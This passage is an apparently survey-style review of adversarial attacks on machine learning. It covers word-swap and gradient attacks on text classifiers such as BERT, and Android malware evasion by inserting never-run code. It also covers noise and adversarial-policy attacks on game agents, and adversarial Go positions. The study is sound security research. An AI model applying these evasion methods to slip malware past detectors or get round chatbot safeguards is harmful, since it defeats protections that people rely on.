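On 1,000 reviews that the network had judged correctly, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A simpler version, which kept altering a single copy, succeeded 52% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the genetic algorithm's advantage, because the simpler version also chose its words at random. A thorough greedy search would try every word and change the most damaging one.

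Short texts gave the attacker fewer words to change. In a second test, the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the attacker could change about two words in a sentence that averaged nine, a limit of one quarter. The genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time, while the simpler version never succeeded within that limit. Adding 1,000 altered reviews to the training set did not make the review network more robust, although it learned to classify those reviews almost perfectly.

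*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a more recent attack of this type. Its genetic algorithm needs only the network's output scores and finds candidate replacement words with GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. Alzantot and colleagues used an adjusted version of the same vectors to find near-synonyms.

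### When greedy search comes close to the best attack

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, even for an attacker who knows everything about the network, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They then asked when a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the best single change, gets close to the best possible result.

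Let S be a set of words that the attacker may replace, and f(S) the highest score that the wrong label can reach by replacing only those. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns:

f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y) whenever X is contained in Y

In other words, being allowed to replace one more word w helps the attacker less the more of the other words they can already replace. If f is submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in the score.

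Suppose the attacker may replace two words. Replacing A alone raises the score by 0.30, and replacing B or C alone raises it by 0.25. A's effect overlaps with those of B and C, so replacing A with either of them raises the score by 0.40, while replacing B and C together raises it by 0.50. Greedy search picks A first and ends with 0.40, which is 80% of the best result. Now suppose that replacing D or E alone achieves nothing, but replacing both raises the score by 0.90. The guarantee does not apply because returns increase, and greedy search does not favor either word because neither raises the score alone.

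Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns only for simplified versions of two kinds of text network. The first is a convolutional network that reads non-overlapping groups of words and has no negative weights in its last layer. The proof for this network also assumes that the attacker uses only replacements that raise the response of every filter. The second is a recurrent network, which reads words in order, and its memory is limited to a single number. The theorem does not cover one of the networks they attacked in their experiments, because its memory held 512 numbers.

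Their experiments are more useful as a comparison of search methods. They tested three methods on a convolutional network, giving each the same candidate replacements and letting it change up to 20% of the words. The first made the swaps with the highest estimated gain from a single gradient calculation. The second was a greedy search that ran the network on every candidate. The third used the gradient to find the five words the network was most sensitive to, ran the network on combinations of replacements for them, and repeated the process.

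| Texts | Gradient estimate alone | Greedy search | Gradient picks the words, search picks the replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Email | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The gradient was a poor measure of how much damage a replacement would do, but it was good at identifying which words to try replacing. The combined method was also several times faster than greedy search. Its higher success rate may partly depend on this network, which switched off a random 5% of its internal values on every run. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise could hide the effect of replacing a single word, while the effect of replacing five was easier to detect.

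### Turning the choice into a probability

The remaining approach makes the problem continuous for as long as the search lasts. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, from 2018, used it to train a separate network that chooses which words to change. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, applied it directly to each text. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. The attack gives every word in the vocabulary a score Θ at each position in the text, and turns the scores into weights:

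πⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((Θₖ + gₖ)/T)

This is the softmax function with a temperature T, as in defensive distillation, but with a random number g added to each word's score. Without the random numbers, two words with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and about 99.995% and 0.005% at a temperature of 0.1. The network receives the weighted average of the word vectors, so the loss changes smoothly with the scores, and ordinary gradient descent can improve them.

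A weighted average of several words is not a word, so after the gradient descent finishes, the attack draws complete words according to their probabilities and runs the network on the resulting text. If the network still gives the right label, the attack draws again, up to a fixed number of times. The averages only guide the search, and the attack succeeds only if the network mislabels one of the drawn texts.

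With white-box access, the attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used transformer, from 95.1% to 2.5% on the news reports that HotFlip had also targeted. The best earlier word-swapping attack had reduced it to 10.6%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0%. Researchers have since used gradient-ranked swaps and similar methods against chatbots' safeguards.

### Whether the altered text still means the same

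Guo and colleagues discouraged changes of meaning with two penalties, one for text to which a language model assigned low probability and one for text whose internal representation differed from the original's. Neither penalty ruled out such changes, and the final check only confirmed that the network's answer was wrong. They note that adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so the right answer may have changed for some of their altered texts.

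When Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) applied a stricter test to two leading synonym attacks in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The changes often failed to preserve the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits until people agreed that the meaning had survived, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. The two findings are compatible, because a review can remain hostile even if individual sentences change meaning. But they suggest that many of the early successes depended on a loose standard for preserving meaning.

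One alternative is to fix the perturbation set in advance. *S-GBT* (2026) gives each word a list of neighbours within a set distance of its vector, and aims to prove that no combination of replacements from the lists changes the label. Testing every combination would be impossible, since 20 words with eight neighbours each give 9^20, or about 10^19, versions of the text. The proof's value depends on the lists, which can include words that alter the meaning and omit good paraphrases. Go lacks even an imperfect list of this kind, and Lan and colleagues left replacements out of their attack because the game has no equivalent of a synonym.

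### A list of features is not yet a program

Software detectors usually work on a list of features rather than the program itself. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained networks on DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 Android apps, over 5,000 of them malicious. Each app was represented by a list of zeros and ones that recorded, for example, which permissions it requests. Like the earlier attack on PDF files, this one could only add features, and it used only those that an app declares in its manifest, a file describing what the app needs. At each step it computed the gradient and added the missing feature that most raised the probability of the app being classified as harmless. Up to 85% of the malicious apps got past the networks.

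Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, object that a simple program could spot permissions that an app requests but never uses, and delete them. Their paper sets out four things that anyone attacking real objects should specify:

- *Available transformations*: the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but never removing it.
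- *Preserved semantics*: what must stay the same. For programs this means a set of tests that the original and the altered version must both pass in the same way, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.
- *Plausibility*: whether a person who inspects the object would take it for a normal one.
- *Robustness to preprocessing*: whether the change survives what happens before classification, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

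Satisfying these constraints usually changes more features than the attacker wants. If an app has features x and the attacker wants to change them by δ, the edited app has features

x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. Suppose a detector gives a malicious app a score of 0.4 and blocks everything above zero. Adding one feature would lower the score by 0.6, to −0.2. But the code that produces this feature depends on other code, which adds a second feature and raises the score by 0.3. The altered list gets past the detector, while the real app scores 0.1 and does not.

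Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attacker can modify a real object, such as an app, to fool a classifier only if some list of features within the same limits also fools it. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change of features exactly. This is roughly true of images, whose pixels an attacker can set one by one, but not of apps. Proving that no permitted list of features fools a detector would therefore show that no real app within those limits can fool it either, but finding such a list does not by itself give the attacker a working app.

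They then attacked two detectors, using about 170,000 apps, two-thirds of them for training. One detector was a simple linear classifier, and the other was a hardened version that spread its weights over many features so that an attacker would have to change more of them. The attack inserted code copied from harmless apps, placed so that it would never run. Every altered app fooled its detector, usually in less than two minutes, though this result excludes apps on which the editing tool failed. Evading the hardened detector required changing more features but barely affected the apps' overall statistics any further, so counting changed features had overstated the protection.

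### Testing whether the altered apps work

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Biggio and Roli, reran the released code for this attack. Pierazzi and colleagues had checked that altered apps would install and start on a simulated phone. The new tests covered apps from attacks on both detectors, used a real phone, and also compared the system functions that each app called before and after the change. As released, the older code built only 4 of 100 apps for the linear detector and none for the hardened one.

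| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without a fatal error | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Scano and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(For the third row, the text of *DroidBreaker* gives 38 rather than 32.) Some of the failures may come from differences between the phones and software versions that the two teams used. Once repaired, the older attack still fooled both detectors every time, so the detectors were indeed weak, but the original tests had overestimated the number of working apps. The attack also had much larger side effects than expected. Against the linear detector, it changed about 21 features on average, compared with a predicted 5.

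Scano and colleagues reduced the side effects by working out which features each possible edit would add or remove, then using the gradient to rank the edits instead of the features. This is close to HotFlip's method, except that the attacker can actually make every change in the ranking. On average, their attack changed one feature to evade the linear detector and about six to evade the hardened one. An attack that altered only the feature list, without having to keep an app working, needed just as many changes.

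*PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which side effects did not noticeably weaken attacks on a refined version of DREBIN's features. Testers now often evaluate attacks that alter feature lists separately from attacks that alter the apps themselves. For example, the competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) tested each detector against altered lists of up to 1.46 million features and, separately, against altered apps.

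### Attacks that obey rules about the data, 2025 and 2026

Much recent work concerns tables, such as customer records, in which some columns hold categories and others must agree with one another. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 19 gradient attacks on such data and found that 13 were image attacks adapted to respect these rules. One version of PGD applies the rules while following the gradient. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) combines it with an evolutionary search for small changes that fool the network and break as few rules as possible.

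*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adds a penalty for each broken rule to the attacker's objective and adjusts the penalties during the search. The method can also learn the rules from the data when nobody has written them down. Its success rates were 2.9% to 47.9% higher than those of the strongest existing attack. The penalties make invalid records less likely but do not exclude them, so an attacker still has to check the final result. Learned rules may also be incomplete.

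An attack on tabular data can break the rules of even the simplest kind of column. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) examined a "State" column, in which each record has exactly one value. If 1,000 records each switch to another value, there are at most 2,000 changes, because each record leaves one category and enters another. An attack that ignored the one-value rule made more changes than that, so some records must have ended up with several states or none. Making the attack obey the rule added little to its running time.

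## The first attacks on game-playing agents, 2016 to 2020

A human player exposed a weakness in a game-playing network with an ordinary legal move a year before researchers began computing attacks on such networks. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, whom *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) calls the best Go player of the previous decade. Lee won only game 4, in which AlphaGo played badly after he placed a stone between two of its stones, a move called a wedge, at move 78.

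Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tweeted that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. Its value network still estimated about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate dropped only at around move 87. us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* reprints the tweets.

Players in a forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), disagreed about whether the wedge works against the best reply. One argued that if it doesn't, AlphaGo had misread an ordinary tactic. Another, Uberdude, relayed Hassabis's remark that AlphaGo had given the wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. Its search had therefore probably spent little time on the move before Lee played it. But after he did, the search started from the new position, and AlphaGo still replied badly and misjudged the game for several moves.

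*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) mentions Lee's win over AlphaGo alongside adversarial examples, because a program that was stronger overall failed after an unexpected move. But one game is weak evidence, and Lee had not searched AlphaGo's network for errors.

### Noise on the screen

The first computed attacks targeted video games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to agents that played the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent's network received the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and rated the possible actions. Huang and colleagues trained the agents with three methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Of these, DQN learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, while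 TRPO and A3C learn a probability for each action.

The attack needs a correct label, which a game screen does not have. Huang and colleagues used the action the network rated highest as the label, assuming that a well-trained agent usually chooses well. DQN always takes its top-rated action, and a tiny change to the screen rarely alters that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore turned DQN's ratings into probabilities with the softmax function to get a usable gradient.

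They limited the noise by its L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm, and set each limit to the norm of a change of ε in every entry. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so under that limit the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. The input has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 entries, so for ε = 0.001 the L1 limit is about 28, which is enough to turn 28 entries from black to white if the rest stay unchanged.

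In many cases, L-infinity noise with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by at least half. Noise this small changes each pixel by about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the screen as an ordinary image file would erase it. For the same ε, the L1 attack did the most damage. In Pong it added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. A person might have followed the false ball too, so this failure is less clearly a mistake than one caused by invisible noise.

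The attacks also transferred between networks. Noise computed from another network trained by the same method did less damage than noise computed from the target itself, and noise from a network trained by a different method did less still. But for most games and larger values of ε, even that noise lowered the score significantly. The L1 attack lost little of its effect when it transferred between training methods, which is relevant to board games because an attacker there can make only a few large changes.

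Kos and Song (2017) independently found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that very small perturbations easily fooled an A3C agent playing Pong.

### Choosing when to attack

Huang and colleagues added noise to every screen, although many of an agent's choices hardly matter. When the ball in Pong is far away, for instance, the agent can move up or down without losing the point. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore attacked only when the agent had a strong preference. They measured the preference in state s as

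c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability the agent gives to action a. Suppose the ball is close and the agent gives "up" 0.90, "stay" 0.07 and "down" 0.03. Then c is 0.87. With the ball far away, the probabilities might be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and c is only 0.03. If the threshold is 0.5, the attacker alters only the first screen. Lin and colleagues then used a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack to make the agent prefer the action it had rated lowest.

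In five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the screens lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong. Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially vulnerable in Pong, so which training method is more vulnerable seems to depend on the attack.

A second attack steered the agent towards a state of the attacker's choice:

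1. Train a separate network to predict future screens from a sequence of actions.
2. Sample 2,000 action sequences and keep the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target. Sample new sequences similar to those, and repeat.
3. Alter the current screen so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. Plan again from the state that results.

In three of the five games, this brought the agent close to the target more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the screens are harder to predict. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent, but because Lin and colleagues generated the targets by random play, it leaves open whether the agent can be steered into a disastrous position.

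### The game itself stays the same

These attackers change only what the agent sees. The false ball in Pong never exists in the game, which continues with the real ball. The altered screen therefore doesn't have to show a legal position, and the right action is still the one that suits the real game. Attacking a Go program in this way would mean feeding it a false board while the real stones stayed where they were, which an ordinary opponent cannot do.

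Agents are still vulnerable to such noise. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to move. They trained some with an attacker that altered the robots' readings of their own state, and others without one. The table shows the average total reward without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

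| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Robust training, no attack | Robust training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced these robots' normal reward by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable in principle when the noise is too small to change the right action, because the best ordinary strategy is then also the most robust one. They blame the training process, in which a very strong attacker creates many mediocre strategies that small adjustments cannot improve. Their method varies the attacker's strength and consistently does better than plain robust training.

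### An opponent who may only play the game

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) removed the attacker's direct control over the victim's input. Their attacker is the other player in a two-player game and can change what the victim sees only by acting in the game. Similarly, a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels.

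The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's weights, which made the victim part of the attacker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning could find a way to beat it. The attacker saw only the victim's actions and received a reward at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Training the attacker took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

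In the contest *You Shall Not Pass*, the victim has to run past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker from the original self-play training won 47% of the time, while the adversarial policy won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the victim often fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested a masked victim to find out whether seeing the opponent caused the falls. They replaced the victim's readings of the opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a contest.

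| Blocker | Wins against the normal victim | Wins against the masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial policy | 86% | at most 1% |

The victim did worse when it could not see a normal blocker, but became almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversarial policy. This is strong evidence that the adversarial policy won through what the victim saw, since a blocker that physically obstructed the victim would still have done so when hidden.

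Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the result either. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time in *You Shall Not Pass* and sumo wrestling. They won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout, so there the victims were also weak against unfamiliar behaviour that nobody had optimised to beat them.

The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a player who falls loses. The adversarial policy learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling opponent. Against the other two victims, the adversarial policy won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did. The attack did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker controls fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 numbers instead of 24. But a four-legged robot may also be harder to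 topple, so the comparison can't confirm their explanation.

Gleave and colleagues also tried to protect the runner by training it further against the adversarial policy. This cut the policy's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent largely avoided the problem, though the normal blocker still won about ten percentage points more often than it had against the original runner. They then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and found new adversarial policies that won at least as often as the old one. These tripped the runner instead of confusing it, which suggests that the extra training had removed one weakness and left others.

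### Searching for the best response

Self-play trains a player against opponents much like itself, so it can leave weaknesses that only a different kind of opponent would exploit. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given player. A player's exploitability is how far its result against a best response falls short of what perfect play would guarantee. In Go, if a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and each side plays both colours equally often, perfect play guarantees an average of 0. A program that loses 90% of its games to some opponent averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so its exploitability is at least 0.8 out of a possible 1.

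Computing exploitability exactly can require going through the whole game. Researchers have done this for a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, but Go has about 10^170. In *Approximate Exploitability*, which first appeared in 2020, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) instead trained a network to approximate the best response. Their method resembles AlphaZero's, except that the tree search looks for the best move only on the attacker's turns and uses the victim's network to choose moves on the victim's turns. It can therefore find traps that this victim would fall into, even if a good player would avoid them.

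The result is a lower bound, because a better attacker might win more often. Timbers and colleagues came close to the exact answer in small games where they could compute it, but the bound can be loose in larger games. In poker, their attacker won 1.26 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program. A simpler attack designed for poker, with its bets restricted in the early rounds, had won 4.02 per hand against the original Slumbot.

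For Go, the researchers trained two AlphaZero-style programs that differed in how they learned the value output. To save time, the attacker's search used only the victim's policy output, but the victim played with 800 search visits per move.

| Program | Wins against the other program | Attacker's wins against it |
|---|---|---|
| Value learned from final results | 23% | about 20% |
| Value learned partly from later estimates in the same game | 77% | about 40% |

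The stronger program lost to the attacker twice as often. Timbers and colleagues warn that only playing the two programs against each other would not reveal this. However, they then trained the attacker in stages, against a victim using 1 visit, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, and the attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. The earlier win rates were therefore far below what an attacker could achieve, so they are weak evidence about which program is more exploitable.

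A 90% win rate alone does not show that the victim makes absurd mistakes, since a generally stronger player would also win most games. Timbers and colleagues ran no test on Go comparable to the masking test. They also trained for 100,000 steps instead of AlphaZero's 800,000, so the result may not hold for a fully trained program. Wang and colleagues later used adversarial policies to defeat KataGo.

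### Bystanders and game settings, 2024 to 2026

An attacker can be a bystander rather than the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that take no direct part in the victim's task, rewarding them when the victims suffered damage or made slow progress. On four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, these bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96%. In two driving simulations, the reductions were 80% and 40%.

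Other researchers search for starting situations in which a fixed agent fails. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced a method called MADRID for this and tested it on TiZero, a strong agent for simulated football. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) explains, MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. It repeatedly alters a stored situation, lets TiZero and a reference agent play from it, and keeps the new version if TiZero falls further behind the reference agent. The reference agent does better from the same start, so TiZero's failure can't be explained by a hopeless situation. An examiner serves a similar purpose for Go positions.

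*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses a planning program for the same purpose. If the planner can complete a task that the agent fails, the agent is at fault. If the planner runs out of time, the cause is unclear, so the test depends on a fast planner.

These searches can also overcount failures. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a network on records of an agent's training to predict which settings the agent will fail in, then searches for settings with a high predicted risk. Some of the recorded failures come from early in training, and the finished agent may no longer fail in those settings. A search that starts from known failures may also find them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns every setting with the finished agent and counts only new failures.

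*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) examined where such failures occur. Many clustered in regions predictable from the task, and agents trained by different methods failed in the same regions. Others were isolated points outside those regions, where knowledge of the task does little to help a tester find them.

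## Defining a small, legal change to a Go position, 2022

In November 2022 Lan and colleagues set out to alter Go positions the way others had altered photographs, but they could not simply reuse the methods for images. An extra stone on a board is easy to see, unlike faint noise in a photograph. Because positions are discrete, an attacker also has to search a huge number of combinations instead of following the gradient. Go programs also look ahead using tree search, which with unlimited visits would find the best move however bad the network's outputs were.

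In the conference version of the paper, Lan and colleagues add that people cannot act as judges. Anyone can tell whether a picture still shows a panda, but people may not notice when a superhuman program makes a mistake.

Another difficulty is that one stone can decide who wins. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the program on 22 endgame puzzles that White wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. In one, only the move K1 wins. Adding a stone to such a position could easily change the right answer, and the new position would then not be an adversarial example.

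The linearity argument of 2014 gives little reason to expect two stones to fool a Go network. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, matched noise shifted the score by 1.0. Switching two entries from 0 to 1 shifts it by at most 0.2, which lowers the probability of the right label only from 62% to 57%. But a Go network is not linear, and some of its inputs may matter far more than others, so two stones might still be enough.

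### Adding moves to the end of the game record

Lan and colleagues treat a position as the list of moves that led to it, a₀ to aₜ₋₁, and add two more:

a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, b₀, b₁

Both added moves are legal, so the new position is also legal and its history is consistent. After the two moves, it is the same player's turn again.

In the *one-step attack*, one of the two moves is a pass, so the board gains a single stone. If it is Black's turn, either Black plays a black stone and White passes, or Black passes and White plays a white stone. In the *two-step attack*, both players place a stone, so the board gains one of each colour.

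### Equal value and meaningless moves

The right answer must also stay the same. Let V(s) be the chance of winning, from 0 to 1, that the examiner gives the player to move in position s. Lan and colleagues accept an altered position s′ only if the same player is to move and

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

They also require each added stone to be meaningless by itself. A move a is meaningless if

|V(s) − V(F(s, a))| ≤ 0.1

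where F(s, a) is the position after move a and a pass by the other player. If both players passed, the board would stay as it was, so the formula compares playing a with passing.

The second condition excludes stones that matter but cancel out. Suppose Black's chance of winning is 0.60, an extra black stone raises it to 0.85, and an extra white stone then lowers it to 0.62. The total change is 0.02, so the first condition holds, but a person would have trouble seeing that the two stones balance. The first condition is also needed, because two stones that each lower the chance by 0.08 could together lower it by 0.16.

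Lan and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose 0.1 because its results were easier for people to understand. The threshold limits the change in the chance of winning, not in the score. When one player is far ahead, a stone can be worth several points but hardly affect that chance. In one of their examples, an added white stone at J3 can capture a black stone. This helps White, but not enough to change the chance of winning, so the move counts as meaningless. A person could confirm this only by carefully counting both players' territory.

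### Settled territory

Most meaningless moves were in territory that one player already controlled, and Lan and colleagues allowed only those moves in their main Go experiments. People can usually check such moves faster, and the rules help explain why they are harmless. Kharma and Schintke (2026) point out in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* that playing in one's own territory doesn't lower a player's score under area scoring, which the Tromp-Taylor rules use. A player with 20 stones around 10 empty points has 30 points, and filling one of those points leaves 21 stones and 9 empty points, which is still 30. A stone placed in the opponent's territory is normally captured.

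A group of stones usually needs two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, to be safe from capture. Filling one of them can kill the group, but occasionally it is the right move. Kharma and Schintke wrote a program that solves small boards exactly, and on a 1-by-12 board it found a win for Black that depends on filling an eye. Black fills the eye and White captures three stones, which changes the positions that the rule against repetition forbids later.

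These experiments define territory using the KataGo network's prediction of who will own each point at the end of the game, which runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black. Wu (2019) added this output in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* to make training more efficient. Lan and colleagues count a point as territory if the output is above 0.8 or below −0.8, which corresponds to a chance of about 90% that the player will keep it.

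A stricter definition could have used a version of Benson's algorithm that Wu mentions, which can prove that an area is safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. But little territory meets this standard in the middle of a game. Kharma and Schintke also show that a pass can overturn the algorithm's result. In one of their positions, the algorithm gives Black all nine points, but Black has just passed. If White passes too, the game ends with three points each, and White wins on komi. The one-step attack always adds a pass, though this should rarely matter in the middle of a game.

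### The examiner and its hint

The examiner was KataGo using 800 visits. It was by far the strongest of the four programs in the study, winning more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both used 800 visits. But KataGo was also one of the programs under attack, so the examiner could make the same mistake as the target.

Lan and colleagues therefore give the examiner a hint, which is the best move a* that it found in the original position. They play a* on the altered board, run the examiner on the result, and use the corrected value

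V*(s′) = max( V(s′), 1 − V(T(s′, a*)) )

where T(s′, a*) is the position after a*. It is then the opponent's turn, so the formula subtracts the opponent's chance of winning from 1.

Suppose Black has a 90% chance of winning because of a large capture. On the altered board, the examiner misses the capture and gives Black only a 30% chance, so without the hint the attack would reject the position as too different from the original. With the hint, Black makes the capture, and the examiner then gives White a 12% chance, which makes Black's corrected chance 88%. The hint lets the attack find adversarial examples even when the target and the examiner are the same program.

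The correction takes the maximum, so it can raise the estimate but never lower it. The hint therefore does not help if the examiner overestimates the value of the altered position.

### A weaker player to check the result

The examiner's evaluation alone would not convince a human player, so Lan and colleagues want examples in which a much weaker verifier, such as an amateur, can confirm that the added stones do not matter and that the program's answer is wrong. Such examples are harder to find when the verifier is weaker.

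This requirement excludes many known weaknesses of Go programs. Researchers had already found problems in which a program gives the best move a probability of almost zero. But the program's losing move still looks reasonable to an amateur who has seen the solution, so these problems are hard for people too.

The search runs without a verifier because a person could not check every candidate. But a person will probably be able to check what the search finds, because of the conditions on territory and meaningless moves.

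### Value attacks and policy attacks

A value attack makes the program misjudge who is winning. If v is the target's own estimate of the chance of winning, the attack succeeds when

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η

The target must be roughly right about the original position and badly wrong about the altered one. The main experiments set η to 0.5 or 0.7. An error above 0.5 means the target and the examiner disagree about who is ahead.

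A policy attack makes the program choose a bad move. It is not enough for the choice to change, because a Go position often has several good moves. Let a be the target's choice in the original position, a′ its choice in the altered one, and Q(s, a) the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning after move a in position s. The attack must meet four conditions:

- a is a good move in the original position: |Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15
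- a′ is a bad move in the altered position: |Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)| ≥ η
- a is still good in the altered position: |Q(s′, a) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1 (the published pseudocode has 0.15)
- a′ was already bad in the original position: |Q(s, a′) − V(s)| ≥ η

The last two conditions let the verifier compare the same two moves on both boards. The attack also skips positions where the player's chance of winning is below η, because no move could lower it by that much.

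The paper's main example comes from a game AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black can capture a large group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits does so. After the attack adds stones at B19 and P1, KataGo plays E11 instead, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger capture.

Suppose Black's chance of winning is 0.90 in the original position and 0.88 in the altered one. If playing E1 keeps those chances and playing E11 lowers them to 0.27 and 0.25, then playing E11 loses 0.63 on both boards. All four conditions then hold for η = 0.5, but not for η = 0.7.

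### How small the change is

If there are no captures, adding two stones changes 16 of the 6,137 entries in the input to AlphaGo Zero's network. The input includes the last eight positions, and two more moves replace each of these with the position two moves later, which has two extra stones. The attacker's choice of stones determines only three of the changes, and the last moves of the real game determine the other 13. In the linear example, three entries could shift the score by at most 0.3, while the other 13 could shift it by up to 1.3 in a direction the attacker does not choose.

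KataGo's network, as Wu described it in 2019, receives the current board and five planes that mark the last five moves. Adding two moves changes ten entries across these five planes, in addition to the two entries for the new stones. Other planes record which strings are short of liberties or easy to capture, and some of these may also change. A separate set of inputs records which of the last five moves were passes.

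The record of recent moves helps the network. In a passage reprinted in Hoffmann's forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* (2025), Wu explains that in self-play a search much stronger than the bare network chose those moves. The network can therefore learn to predict what should follow on the assumption that those moves were good. A meaningless move breaks this assumption. If White has just played in a dead corner, a network trained on strong play may evaluate White's stones elsewhere as safe.

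Lan and colleagues found signs of this. In the example above, the last real move was White's E3. When they gave KataGo that move as the most recent one, even the bare network chose E1. They concluded that policy attacks often worked because the programs relied too heavily on the last move.

KataGo's training included some bad moves. In 2.5% of positions, the program tried an alternative move, and in one in twenty of those cases, or about one position in 800, it chose the move at random. The network therefore had little practice with pointless moves.

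Wang and colleagues' objection that these positions are unrealistic also rests on the misleading record. But in Go, the record affects which move is best only through the rule against repetition. In the example, the board alone shows that E1 captures the white group, so overlooking it is a real mistake even if the misleading record helps explain it.

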